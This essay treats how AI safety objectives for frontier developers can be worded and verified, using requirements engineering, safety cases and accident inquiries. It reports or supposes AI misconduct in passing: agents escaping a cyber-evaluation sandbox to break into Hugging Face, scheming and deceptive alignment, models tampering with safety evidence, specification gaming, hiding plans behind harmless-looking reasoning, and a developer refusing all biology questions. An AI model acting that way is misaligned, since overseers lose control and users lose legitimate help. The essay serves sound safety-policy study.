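# Specifying verifiable safety objectives for AI developers before technical work begins

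## What a safety objective is, and who sets, pursues and checks it

A safety objective states the safety result a developer must achieve, but not how to achieve it. In AI, these developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The results concern very large harms from models that help someone build a weapon, break into critical computer systems or escape their operators' control. Companies began publishing policies on these harms in 2023. Some of these policies now also serve to meet legal duties, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does under a California statute and the European Union's AI Act.

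Much of the difficulty is in wording the objective so that engineers have room to choose their methods and an outsider can tell afterwards whether they succeeded. Wording that meets one of these needs can fail to meet the other.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a version of the objective "the model must not help a novice make a biological weapon", and each had to decide what the words cover. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and measures help against what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model that only repeats a textbook therefore gives no help in this sense. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns whether the model could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Neither company quantifies the help in this wording.

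### The same demand as objective, method and process duty

As an objective, the demand describes a state of the world. In Anthropic's wording, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using its products or by stealing the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a thief could run them without the developer's protections. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry. It expects to meet the standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

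A method is the technique, design or procedure a developer picks to reach the objective. The obvious method here is a classifier, a second model that monitors the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous exchanges. Anthropic lists classifiers next to the recommendation, as part of its own plan, and promises to keep them at least as robust as its first-generation classifiers.

The third form is a process duty, such as "run tests for biological weapons knowledge every quarter".

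A developer can carry out its safety measures and still miss the objective. It may run its classifier continuously while users get past it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to evade the protections. It may also hold every quarterly test on time and fail them all. A developer could also meet the objective without a particular measure. If it removed the dangerous knowledge from the model, it would need no classifier, although *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that nobody has yet made such removal work well enough.

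Process duties persist because they are easy to check. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest round had finished three days late. Checking the deadline only requires comparing dates, but missing it doesn't show whether a novice could have got help from the model. Anthropic thought the delay made the tests better.

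### From the objective to a pass mark

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from a model, such as the classifier, security for its weights, or limits on who may use it. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stated safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic describes this as an if-then commitment: if a model's biological skills pass a certain point, stricter protections apply.

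The two companies' sentences about novices are thresholds of this kind. Neither company promises never to build a model that could help a novice. A developer can therefore succeed in the running example either because the model lacks the knowledge or because safeguards keep novices from getting the knowledge it has. To show the first, the developer tests the model without safeguards, while showing the second requires a red team, a group of people who deliberately attack the safeguards.

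A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. This threshold is exact, but no one can observe the probability directly, because a developer would have to watch for millions of years or across millions of systems.

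So developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result they want. Shah and colleagues describe the steps. Analysts first identify plausible ways someone could cause severe harm and the model abilities that would make them possible. They then assemble tasks that require these abilities and match the capability threshold to a score on the tasks. For the novice case, the tasks might be questions about why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The test and its passing score are the acceptance criterion, and the results, with an account of how the testers obtained them, are the evidence.

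OpenAI sets performance levels in advance, but it treats some of its tests as able only to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A low score is reassuring, but a high score does not prove that the model would help a real novice with a real weapon. Even a low score is less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI treats any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and prompts may later draw out more.

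Someone then has to explain why the evidence is enough, which is the purpose of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In the novice example, the developer would have to argue from a score on laboratory questions to the odds of an attack, which is a large inference.

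### Setter, developer and overseer

Every objective involves a setter, who decides what result the developer must achieve, the developer, who pursues it, and an overseer, who judges whether the developer achieved it. Buhl and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent party such as an auditor reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the decision.

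In practice, one party often holds two of the roles. A developer that sets its own objective can also change it. After missing a testing deadline in 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, on the ground that the shorter one led to rushed work. That reason may well be sound, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to make the change.

When the developer is also the overseer, it assesses its own work. OpenAI, for example, decides whether its models have crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. Such decisions do not always favour the company. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in a framework it first published in December 2023, for a forthcoming model called Astra. It kept much of its own work on the model paused until it met stricter security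 requirements. But even when self-assessment is honest, people testing a safeguard they built are likely to miss the same attacks they missed when designing it, a problem Shah and colleagues call shared blind spots. They recommend a separate red team, inside or outside the company.

A regulator that both writes the objective and judges whether it has been met avoids those conflicts but creates another. It can interpret its own wording strictly or loosely after seeing the result, so the developer does not know what standard it must meet until the regulator decides. An acceptance criterion agreed beforehand limits that discretion.

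Sometimes one company sets, pursues and checks the objective. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until it had "more evidence of alignment" (that the model behaves as intended). OpenAI chose the condition, did the work to meet it and would decide when it had been met. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders had no standard against which to check that decision.

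Anthropic and OpenAI now call for some separation of these roles. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements, which would give government the role of setting objectives.

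### Before what?

"Before technical work begins" can refer to four different moments, and the evidence at hand differs at each.

The earliest time to set an objective is before a research programme begins, when no model exists yet and the objective mainly steers what people work on. *How to specify an alignment target*, an essay on what one would need to write down to align an AI system, recommends defining success early in any research agenda. Anthropic now publishes goals for its safety research and grades itself on them in public, though it does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to launch a set of ambitious security projects, which Anthropic counted as achieved in April 2026 because the projects had started. Another is for its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. This second goal specifies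 a result, which someone could check by running the comparison.

Before a training run, the model does not yet exist, so the developer has to argue from smaller models and forecasts. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case could inform the decision to start a run. OpenAI's decision to hold back a run in August 2026 is an informal example, in which the company used smaller-scale training to gather its evidence.

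The third moment is before use inside the company. The novice example barely applies here. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model with "High" biological capability needs security controls whether or not it is deployed externally, but needs safeguards against misuse only if it is. This makes some sense because a developer's staff are a small and known group, and a stranger is more likely to get access through theft. For other objectives, internal use is the first concern. Anthropic expects the danger of AI systems sabotaging human work to arise first inside AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. An objective meant to address that danger would have to take effect before release.

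Release is the fourth moment and the most familiar. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A single policy can also set more than one deadline, so saying only that a company sets its safeguards "in advance" tells readers little. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability and during development for those with "Critical" capability.

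### The developer's objective and the model's goal

An objective for a developer is a demand on an organisation. Engineers may also try to give the model itself a goal, such as refusing to assist with weapons, but either can be met without the other. A developer might meet the novice objective with a model that has no tendency to refuse, by restricting access and monitoring use. Shah and colleagues plan for such measures as a second line of defence in case training produces a model with the wrong goals. A developer whose model refuses perfectly can still miss its objective if a thief can copy the weights and train the refusals away.

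Research on the model's side has produced a vocabulary that is useful on both sides. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Rudner and Toner (2021) illustrate the distinction in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* with a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is that the robot moves the mug promptly and breaks nothing. The design specification is a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the robot then does in a real kitchen.

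The first gap, between what designers want and the formula they write, allows what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, a boat in a racing game learned to circle a harbour collecting points and never finished the race. A better formula does not remove the second gap, because a system can learn to pursue the wrong goal competently even when its designers trained it with a correct specification (DeepMind, 2022).

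Rudner and Toner also apply the scheme to people. In their example, managers want staff to understand a topic, so they require a yearly training session, which the staff attend but mostly ignore. Overseers can face the same problem with a safety objective if a developer takes the quarterly test without pursuing the objective behind it. Here the setter's wish corresponds to the ideal specification, the written criterion to the design specification, and the developer's conduct to the robot's behavior in the kitchen.

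Many researchers similarly split the alignment problem into choosing a target and hitting it. Choosing the target looks like a matter for politics or philosophy, and hitting it looks like one for engineers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a three-part version from safety engineering: specify and validate the desired behaviour, design a system that meets the specification, and verify that it does. These steps correspond fairly well to the roles of setter, developer and overseer.

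*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) relays an objection to this split from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that different targets need different data, which vary in cost and reliability, so the choice of target partly determines which techniques can work, and that some moral theories suit machine learning better than others. *How to specify an alignment target* makes a similar objection, with an example. When Anthropic first trained an assistant to be "helpful and harmless", it wrote no detailed specification of either word. Crowd workers rated the model's answers and their ratings became the definition, so the training method supplied the target.

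If that is common, a setter who writes the objective before the engineering starts may ask for something that nobody can build or measure. It can still make sense to state objectives early, but the wording is harder to choose, and anyone who has to write the sentence about the novice faces three questions. The first is whether the sentence should specify a limit on deaths, a property of the model, or the performance of a classifier. The second is how an overseer could check it. The third is what improves or gets worse when the setter fixes the wording before anyone knows how to meet it.

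## Separating the goal from the method

A setter who wants to fix a goal and leave the method open needs a way to tell the two apart. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must achieve before anyone builds it. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field an exact account of the difference in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), and in 2000 they condensed it into a reference model with Carl and Elsa Gunter. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had settled basic questions such as what it means to refine a requirement.

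### Requirement, specification and assumption

Zave and Jackson begin by dividing the world in two. The machine is whatever the engineers are going to build. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, as the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from the 1997 paper, puts it. Three kinds of statement then need separating:

- A requirement, R, describes how people want the environment to be.
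- A specification, S, describes what the machine does at its boundary with the environment, using only signals that the machine can read or set.
- The domain assumptions, K, describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.

The engineers have done their job when

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from those on its left. If the assumptions (K) are true and the machine meets its specification (S), the requirement must hold. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde adds that K and S must not contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an engineer with inconsistent assumptions could "prove" any safety requirement.

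R is the safety objective. The method covers both choosing S and building a machine that satisfies it. *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson* (Verhoeff, 2003) reproduces a passage in which Jackson distinguishes "what" from "how" by location, saying that to find out what a system does, one looks at the world around it. A setter can therefore check a draft objective by asking whether it describes the world or the machine. "No novice gets significant help with a biological weapon" is about people outside the machine. "The model's outputs pass through a classifier" is about the machine, so a setter who writes it has chosen a method, perhaps without noticing.

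### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, overran the runway and went over an earth bank. Ladkin, who analysed the crew manual's description of the braking system, reports that two people died. Jackson used the accident to show how a system can meet its specification but still fail its requirement.

A pilot slows a landed plane partly with reverse thrust, which turns the engines' push forwards. Reverse thrust in the air could be catastrophic, so the software blocks it until the plane is down. In simplified form:

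- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.
- S: the software makes reverse thrust available if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- K: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.

The proof takes two substitutions. Replacing "the sensors are sending pulses" in S with "the wheels are turning", and then replacing that with "the plane is moving on the runway", gives R.

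On a wet runway, though, a plane's tyres can ride on a film of water without turning, which is called aquaplaning. The plane is moving on the runway, but the sensors don't detect it, so the software keeps reverse thrust blocked when the pilot needs it. S is true but R is false. Engineers could test the software against its specification for years without finding a fault, because the fault is in K.

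The accident was less clear-cut than this example. Van Lamsweerde, who applies the example to the braking logic in general, writes only that the false assumption might have caused the overrun. Engineers can also use better evidence than wheel rotation. *Requirement Generation for Highly Integrated Aircraft Systems* (2018), written mostly by engineers at the aircraft maker Embraer, describes a reverser whose logic uses the plane's speed, the weight on its wheels and the position of its spoilers, the panels that reduce lift on the wings. R is the same, but the different S requires a different K. Instead of assuming that wheels turn on a wet runway, the designers have to assume that a landed plane presses down hard enough on its wheels for the sensors to register it.

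So a setter can write R once and keep it unchanged, but K changes with each method a developer chooses. An overseer who has approved one method knows little about the next, even when the objective is identical.

Van Lamsweerde describes obstacle analysis, a procedure for finding bad assumptions. Engineers suppose that an assumption is false and work backwards to concrete conditions that would make it false, stopping when an expert can judge how likely and how serious those conditions are. His example is an automatic handbrake that releases when engine speed rises, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Using the analysis, engineers find that the air conditioner also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake would release when the driver did not want to move. They can then narrow the rule or switch to another method, such as a release button.

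He also sorts assumptions by what keeps them true. A law of nature stays true on its own. A hypothesis about the world, for example that nobody uses the handbrake below minus 50 degrees, may stop being true. An expectation about people may need procedures and training to keep it true.

### A sandbox whose isolation is an assumption

AI developers run risky tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems. Suppose the requirement is that no agent under test affects any computer outside the test. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands.) The specification might be that the sandbox allows network connections only to a short list of internal services. Meeting that specification satisfies the requirement only if those services can't pass traffic on to the internet and staff have set up every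 sandbox as documented. Both assumptions are easy to miss because people tend to use the word "sandbox" as though isolation were part of its meaning.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the model-testing organisation METR.

An example with invented numbers shows how much K can matter. Suppose a developer wants at most one escape per 10,000 test runs, and its sandbox stops every escape when staff set it up correctly. If staff mistakenly leave one sandbox in 500 open, and an agent uses such an opening one time in ten, agents will escape in one run out of 5,000. That is twice the limit, even though the software works perfectly. Better filtering would not help, and the developer would have to halve the rate of setup mistakes. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers have few tools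 for deriving specifications from probabilistic requirements like this one. That is unfortunate, because most risk thresholds for AI are probabilistic.

The comparison with aviation also makes the AI problem look easier than it is. Water on a runway defeats the braking logic only by chance, but an agent working on a hacking task may search for exactly the conditions under which K is false. The one-in-ten figure in the example could therefore rise as models become more capable, even if the sandbox stays the same.

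### Who has to know what

When a government writes the rule, it decides who is responsible for K. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. Government can tell the firm what to do, what result to produce, or how to plan.

A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, tells developers what to do. An inspector needs to know very little to enforce "every developer must run a classifier on its model's outputs", because the classifier is either running or not. But whoever drafted the rule had to know that classifiers work, for every developer and for as long as the rule stands. The drafter has in effect written S and vouched for K. If K is false, the harm happens even though every developer has complied.

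A performance-based rule sets the required result, so the regulator needs no opinion on methods, and each developer has to get its own K right. But the regulator must be able to measure the result, which is feasible for smoke from a chimney and much less feasible for a catastrophe that should never happen.

A management-based rule requires a firm to plan by studying its own hazards, choosing controls and writing down how it will check them. Food safety law in many countries works this way, requiring producers to identify where contamination could enter and set a control for each point. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits cases in which firms differ too much for one prescribed method and the government can't easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for the most capable AI models. The overseer must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, which takes more expertise than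 confirming that a required classifier is in place or reading a measurement. An overseer without that expertise can check only that a plan exists, which reduces the rule to a process duty.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines a related choice, between high-level principles and specific rules for frontier AI. Its example of a principle is that AI systems should be safe and secure. One example of a rule is that developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Rules give developers more certainty than principles and are easier to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, whereas principles adapt better.

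A "principle" and a "goal" are different things, and a statement can be specific while leaving the method open. A risk threshold of one in ten million per year is very specific, but a developer may meet it however it can. "Use appropriate security practices" is vague, even though it concerns what the developer does. Whoever sets the objective can therefore leave engineers free to choose their methods without being vague.

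Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They expect the regime to become more rule-based over time and accept that some requirements could be rules already. They base this on assumptions, among other things, that the risks are changing fast and poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives at odds with the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and information but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They write that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer a more rules-heavy approach.

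The last of those assumptions is the weakest. To judge a new safety method, an overseer has to find the assumptions it rests on and decide whether they are true. That takes much of the knowledge needed to write good rules, even though people can often judge work they could not have produced. If regulators don't acquire this knowledge, developers will decide what the principles mean. The rest of the proposal therefore depends on its recommendation to build capacity urgently.

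### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Britain made this change in its offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on the North Sea platform, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in his 1990 report that the leak most probably began when night-shift workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a written permit system to prevent such mistakes, but workers did not follow it properly.

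British offshore law at the time consisted largely of detailed requirements for equipment and procedures. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha only weeks before the explosion, and Cullen judged the inspections too superficial to test the platform's safety. He recommended that regulations mainly set objectives and require the operator of each installation to submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards. He also recommended moving oversight from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. The government accepted his recommendations, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992.

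British safety regulation rests on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that a company may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The principle doesn't prescribe a method, but it makes the required level of safety depend on a judgement about costs, which the regulator must be able to challenge.

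The evidence on results is encouraging but limited. British waters have not had another platform disaster on that scale, but such disasters are so rare that a few decades without one prove little. A more useful comparison comes from the American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which reported that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. American offshore rules were then more prescriptive. But the European figure included Norway, where regulators set goals without requiring British-style safety cases, and the regions may have differed in the work done and in how firms reported deaths. Britain also changed its regulator and its rules at nearly the same time, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from goal-setting and how much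 from a more serious inspectorate.

### How a safety case connects goal and method

Britain had used safety cases well before Piper Alpha. Feakins and colleagues write that safety cases were formally introduced in the nuclear industry in 1965, and cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram. They work through an AI example in the same notation.

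The diagram has a single goal at the top. In the example from Feakins and colleagues, the goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Developers first have to specify the system and the setting in which people will use it. Then they list the hazardous events that could prevent the goal from being met. The example includes two such events. One is a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide aims its developers would reject.

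For each event, the developers estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they reduce the likelihood or severity, and then somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In the weapons branch, the model has learned dangerous information from its training data, and the developers can't remove all of it because there is too much data. So they train the model with human feedback. Users can still persuade the model to ignore this training, so the developers add deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

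Each of these steps can have drawbacks. Human feedback may make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the "risk owner", the party with the legal or organisational duty, has to accept that or spend more on reducing it. For the other branch, Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, which reported that deliberative alignment cut scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The case must then address the remaining fraction openly, and someone must either argue that it is tolerable in this setting or find another control.

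The developers also turn their controls into requirements that engineers can build to, such as the share of dangerous requests a classifier must catch. Feakins and colleagues call these derived safety requirements. They consider setting them one of the hardest parts of the job for advanced AI, because the industry lacks the established standards that car and aircraft makers can derive theirs from.

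The evidence, such as test results and records of design decisions, is at the bottom of the diagram. It can't support a goal without an argument for why it is relevant. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The missing argument should have contained K, in Zave and Jackson's terms. A model's failure at hacking exercises is relevant to real attacks only if the exercises resemble those attacks and the testers elicited the model's best performance.

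If the developer drops its classifier and relies on filtered training data instead, the top-level goal and the hazardous event stay the same. The controls, derived requirements, argument and evidence all change, so the overseer has a new branch to read. The developer is free to choose its method, but it has to present and defend that method.

Feakins and colleagues use this last point to criticize much of the existing work on AI safety cases, which concentrates on tests shortly before release. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its design, and that its not crashing in testing is only one part of the case. An AI developer should likewise be able to point to choices it made before and during training. So an overseer of a fixed goal still has to examine the developer's methods as evidence, without prescribing them.

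### The case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The defence company BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger, but that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe. He thought the whole regime had come to produce documents at the expense of safety. He proposed, among other remedies, renaming the safety case a "risk case" to remind authors to look for risks.

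In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the general argument that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to miss or explain away contrary evidence. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm. Leveson also complained that hardly anyone had compared safety cases with other approaches to see whether they work better. The offshore figures above don't really provide that comparison.

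AI researchers have since raised similar doubts, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. Greenblatt thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that a developer could produce one compelling document and then stop testing.

They reply in their 2026 paper that these critics are describing safety cases done badly. They accept the danger of "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what its authors already believed. To avoid it, they recommend starting the case when development begins and keeping it up to date until the system is retired. The case should rest on a proper risk assessment and a hazard log, with someone working on each unacceptable hazard. Developers who work like this collect evidence as they go, which is what Greenblatt wants from them. The paper also reports that the UK Ministry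 of Defence considered and rejected the idea of "risk cases".

Requiring a safety case to stay current answers Bowen and colleagues better than it answers Leveson, because it gives a developer no point at which testing can stop. But a team that believes in its system can keep a biased document up to date for years. The Nimrod case came from an established company in the tradition that Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to learn from, and knowing the right procedure did not protect that company from bias. Obstacle analysis would partly meet Leveson's objection, because it makes someone start by supposing that each assumption is false. It would work better if that person had no stake in the answer.

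Researchers also disagree about what should happen to methods that work. Some AI researchers have suggested turning successful safety arguments into hard standards, but Feakins and colleagues object that this would remove the flexibility for which regulators adopted safety cases. Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to harden as knowledge grows. The two positions are closer than they look, because Feakins and colleagues would like AI to have something like the safety integrity levels of other industries, which are graded targets for how far a particular safety function must reduce risk. They want standards for the parts of a system but oppose them for the argument about the whole, which seems a sensible distinction.

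### A goal with a method in its name

Someone setting an objective can accidentally prescribe a method with a single word. In October 2026 Anthropic renamed one of its security projects from "provable inference" to "inference verification". Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and the project is meant to give high assurance that nobody has tampered with that output. Anthropic explained that this can be done in several ways, and that the old name suggested a narrower approach than the company thought necessary.

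By then it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. It had also begun signing all its internal traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A digital signature lets the recipient detect changes made after signing, but it doesn't mathematically prove that a given model produced the text. It also has its own domain assumption, that nobody has stolen the signing key. Signing had already caught one rare, harmless fault. It serves the purpose, although it might not have counted under a strict reading of the old name.

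The new name is better because an outsider can now ask whether the outputs are trustworthy without first settling whether anything is "provable". But Anthropic announced the change in the same update in which it judged the project's goal broadly achieved. When a developer rewords a goal while assessing its own work, readers can't easily tell whether it has only dropped the method from the goal or has also lowered the standard. Anthropic would have avoided this doubt if it had stated the intended result at the outset, for example "we will detect any output that did not come from the approved weights".

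### When naming the method works better

Regulators should prescribe some methods rather than leave them all to the developer. In 1989, before the Cullen inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster had reported, the British government required offshore operators to fit emergency shut-off valves to their pipelines. Gas from pipelines connected to Piper Alpha had fed the fire, and it was obvious how a valve would have helped. The requirement specifies a device and roughly where to put it. It stayed in place after the move to goal-setting, and Cullen expected that some detailed rules would always be necessary.

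The valve rule worked as a prescription because its K was about as reliable as any K can be. Gas stops flowing through a closed valve on any platform, whoever runs it. The government could safely vouch for that on behalf of every operator, an inspector could see whether the valve was there, and no operator had a clever alternative that the rule would have excluded. Waiting for each operator to argue its own way to the same conclusion would have taken time and might have led to deaths.

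Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must fine-tune their models with human feedback. It rests on the assumption that this training makes models safe enough, but Feakins and colleagues note that models trained this way still produce harmful output and may become more sycophantic. A law containing that rule would have locked in one imperfect technique among several and let developers who used it claim to have complied.

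A ban is a special case because it rules out one method and leaves the others open. A regulator can write one knowing only that the practice is dangerous, without knowing what is safe, as a mandate would require. This makes bans attractive where the harm would be irreversible and the regulator understands little of the engineering, as with frontier AI. A ban also takes effect before the harm occurs, when a performance-based rule has nothing to measure yet.

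One example comes from a risk that Feakins and colleagues think managers should weigh before development starts. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and overseers can read it. A developer might get better performance from a design that reasons in a form people can't read. A regulator could ban such designs today, and an inspector could check compliance by examining how the model works, without waiting for an accident. A goal-based rule would instead require the developer to show that it can detect dangerous plans in its model, by any method.

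The ban is easier to enforce, but it assumes that a model's readable reasoning is a fair guide to what the model will do. If models come to write harmless-looking reasoning and act otherwise, a developer could obey the ban and the overseer would learn nothing from the text. If researchers instead find a reliable way to read a model's internal state directly, the ban would exclude designs that had become safe. Closed valves can be relied on to stop gas, but a rule about AI reasoning needs continued checking, and it should say who does the checking and what finding would end the rule.

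## At what level to set the objective

Objectives that don't specify a method can still differ greatly in how closely they relate to the engineering. "Nobody uses AI to kill a thousand people" and "the safeguards stop all but one serious attempt in 2,000" both leave the method open, but only the second gives an engineer something to build and a tester something to measure.

### The ladder

The table gives six levels at which a setter could word the demand about novices and biological weapons. The figures are invented.

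| Level | Example objective | Who can verify it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | Nobody uses AI in an attack that kills 1,000 people | Anyone, but only after an attack | Governments, police, suppliers of biological materials and all AI developers together |
| Risk from one developer | The developer's models add less than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of such an attack | Nobody by observation; risk analysts can estimate it | The developer, in part |
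| Model capability | Without safeguards, the model gives a novice no significant help | Testers with access to the unprotected model | The developer's research and training teams |
| Safeguard performance | At most 1 serious attempt in 2,000 gets past the safeguards | A red team with permission to attack | The team that builds the safeguards |
| Model behaviour | The model refuses each of 500 listed requests | Anyone with the list and access to the model | The team that trains the model |
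| Company process | A red team attacks every new model before release | An auditor with access to the records | The company's managers |

If the objective is set at the highest level, such as preventing an attack, nobody can confirm that it has been met, though everyone would recognise a failure. If the true risk of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, an overseer will see no attack in 99.99% of years. If the risk is a hundred times higher, the overseer will still see no attack in 99% of years. A year without an attack is therefore almost no evidence of which risk is the real one.

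The risk from one developer is even harder to observe, because after an attack investigators would have to work out whose model helped and whether the attackers would have succeeded without it. Risks from different developers also add up, so if ten developers each keep theirs to 1 in 10,000 a year, society faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Anyone who sets objectives by starting from a limit for society therefore has to divide that limit among developers, including companies that don't exist yet.

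Objectives near the bottom of the ladder are easy to check, but a model that refuses 500 listed requests may still answer one that isn't on the list, or a listed one translated into another language. Each step down the ladder depends on a domain assumption, for instance that the list resembles what attackers ask, or that the red team is as skilled as the attackers. There are five steps from top to bottom. If each assumption had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 59%.

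### Which goals one party can carry

Requirements engineers have a test for whether a goal is at the right level for the party meant to meet it. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), Letier and van Lamsweerde describe each party in a system (a person, device or program) by which quantities it can observe and which it can control. They assign a goal to a party only if those quantities are enough to meet it.

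Their standard example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump's controller cannot be responsible for the goal "when the water is high, the pump motor runs", because it can neither observe the water nor control the motor directly. It receives a signal from a sensor and sets a switch, so it can be responsible for the goal "when the high-water signal is on, set the switch to on". The sensor must be responsible for sending the signal when the water is high.

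A controller told to turn the switch on whenever the water is high, but not given the sensor's signal, could comply by leaving the switch on forever. Letier and van Lamsweerde rule this out because a party shouldn't be assigned a goal it can meet only by doing much more than the goal requires. An AI developer is in a similar position when its objective depends on something it can't observe. It can meet the objective by refusing every question about biology, which would stop every medical researcher along with the novice, or by releasing nothing.

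Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a party is unable to carry a goal exactly when at least one of five conditions is true:

- The goal refers to something the party can't observe.
- The goal requires control over something the party doesn't control.
- The goal makes the party's present action depend on future events.
- Outside circumstances can make the goal impossible, whatever the party does.
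- The goal has no deadline, so the party can postpone it forever without ever breaking it.

"No catastrophe" fails as an objective because a developer can't see or control what a stranger does in a private laboratory, and because another company's model or a government's weapons programme could also cause the catastrophe. Narrowing the goal to "release no model that anyone will use to cause a catastrophe" removes those outside causes, but whether today's release meets the goal still depends on what users do later. Promises such as "we will develop adequate safeguards" more often lack a deadline, so a company can repeat them every year.

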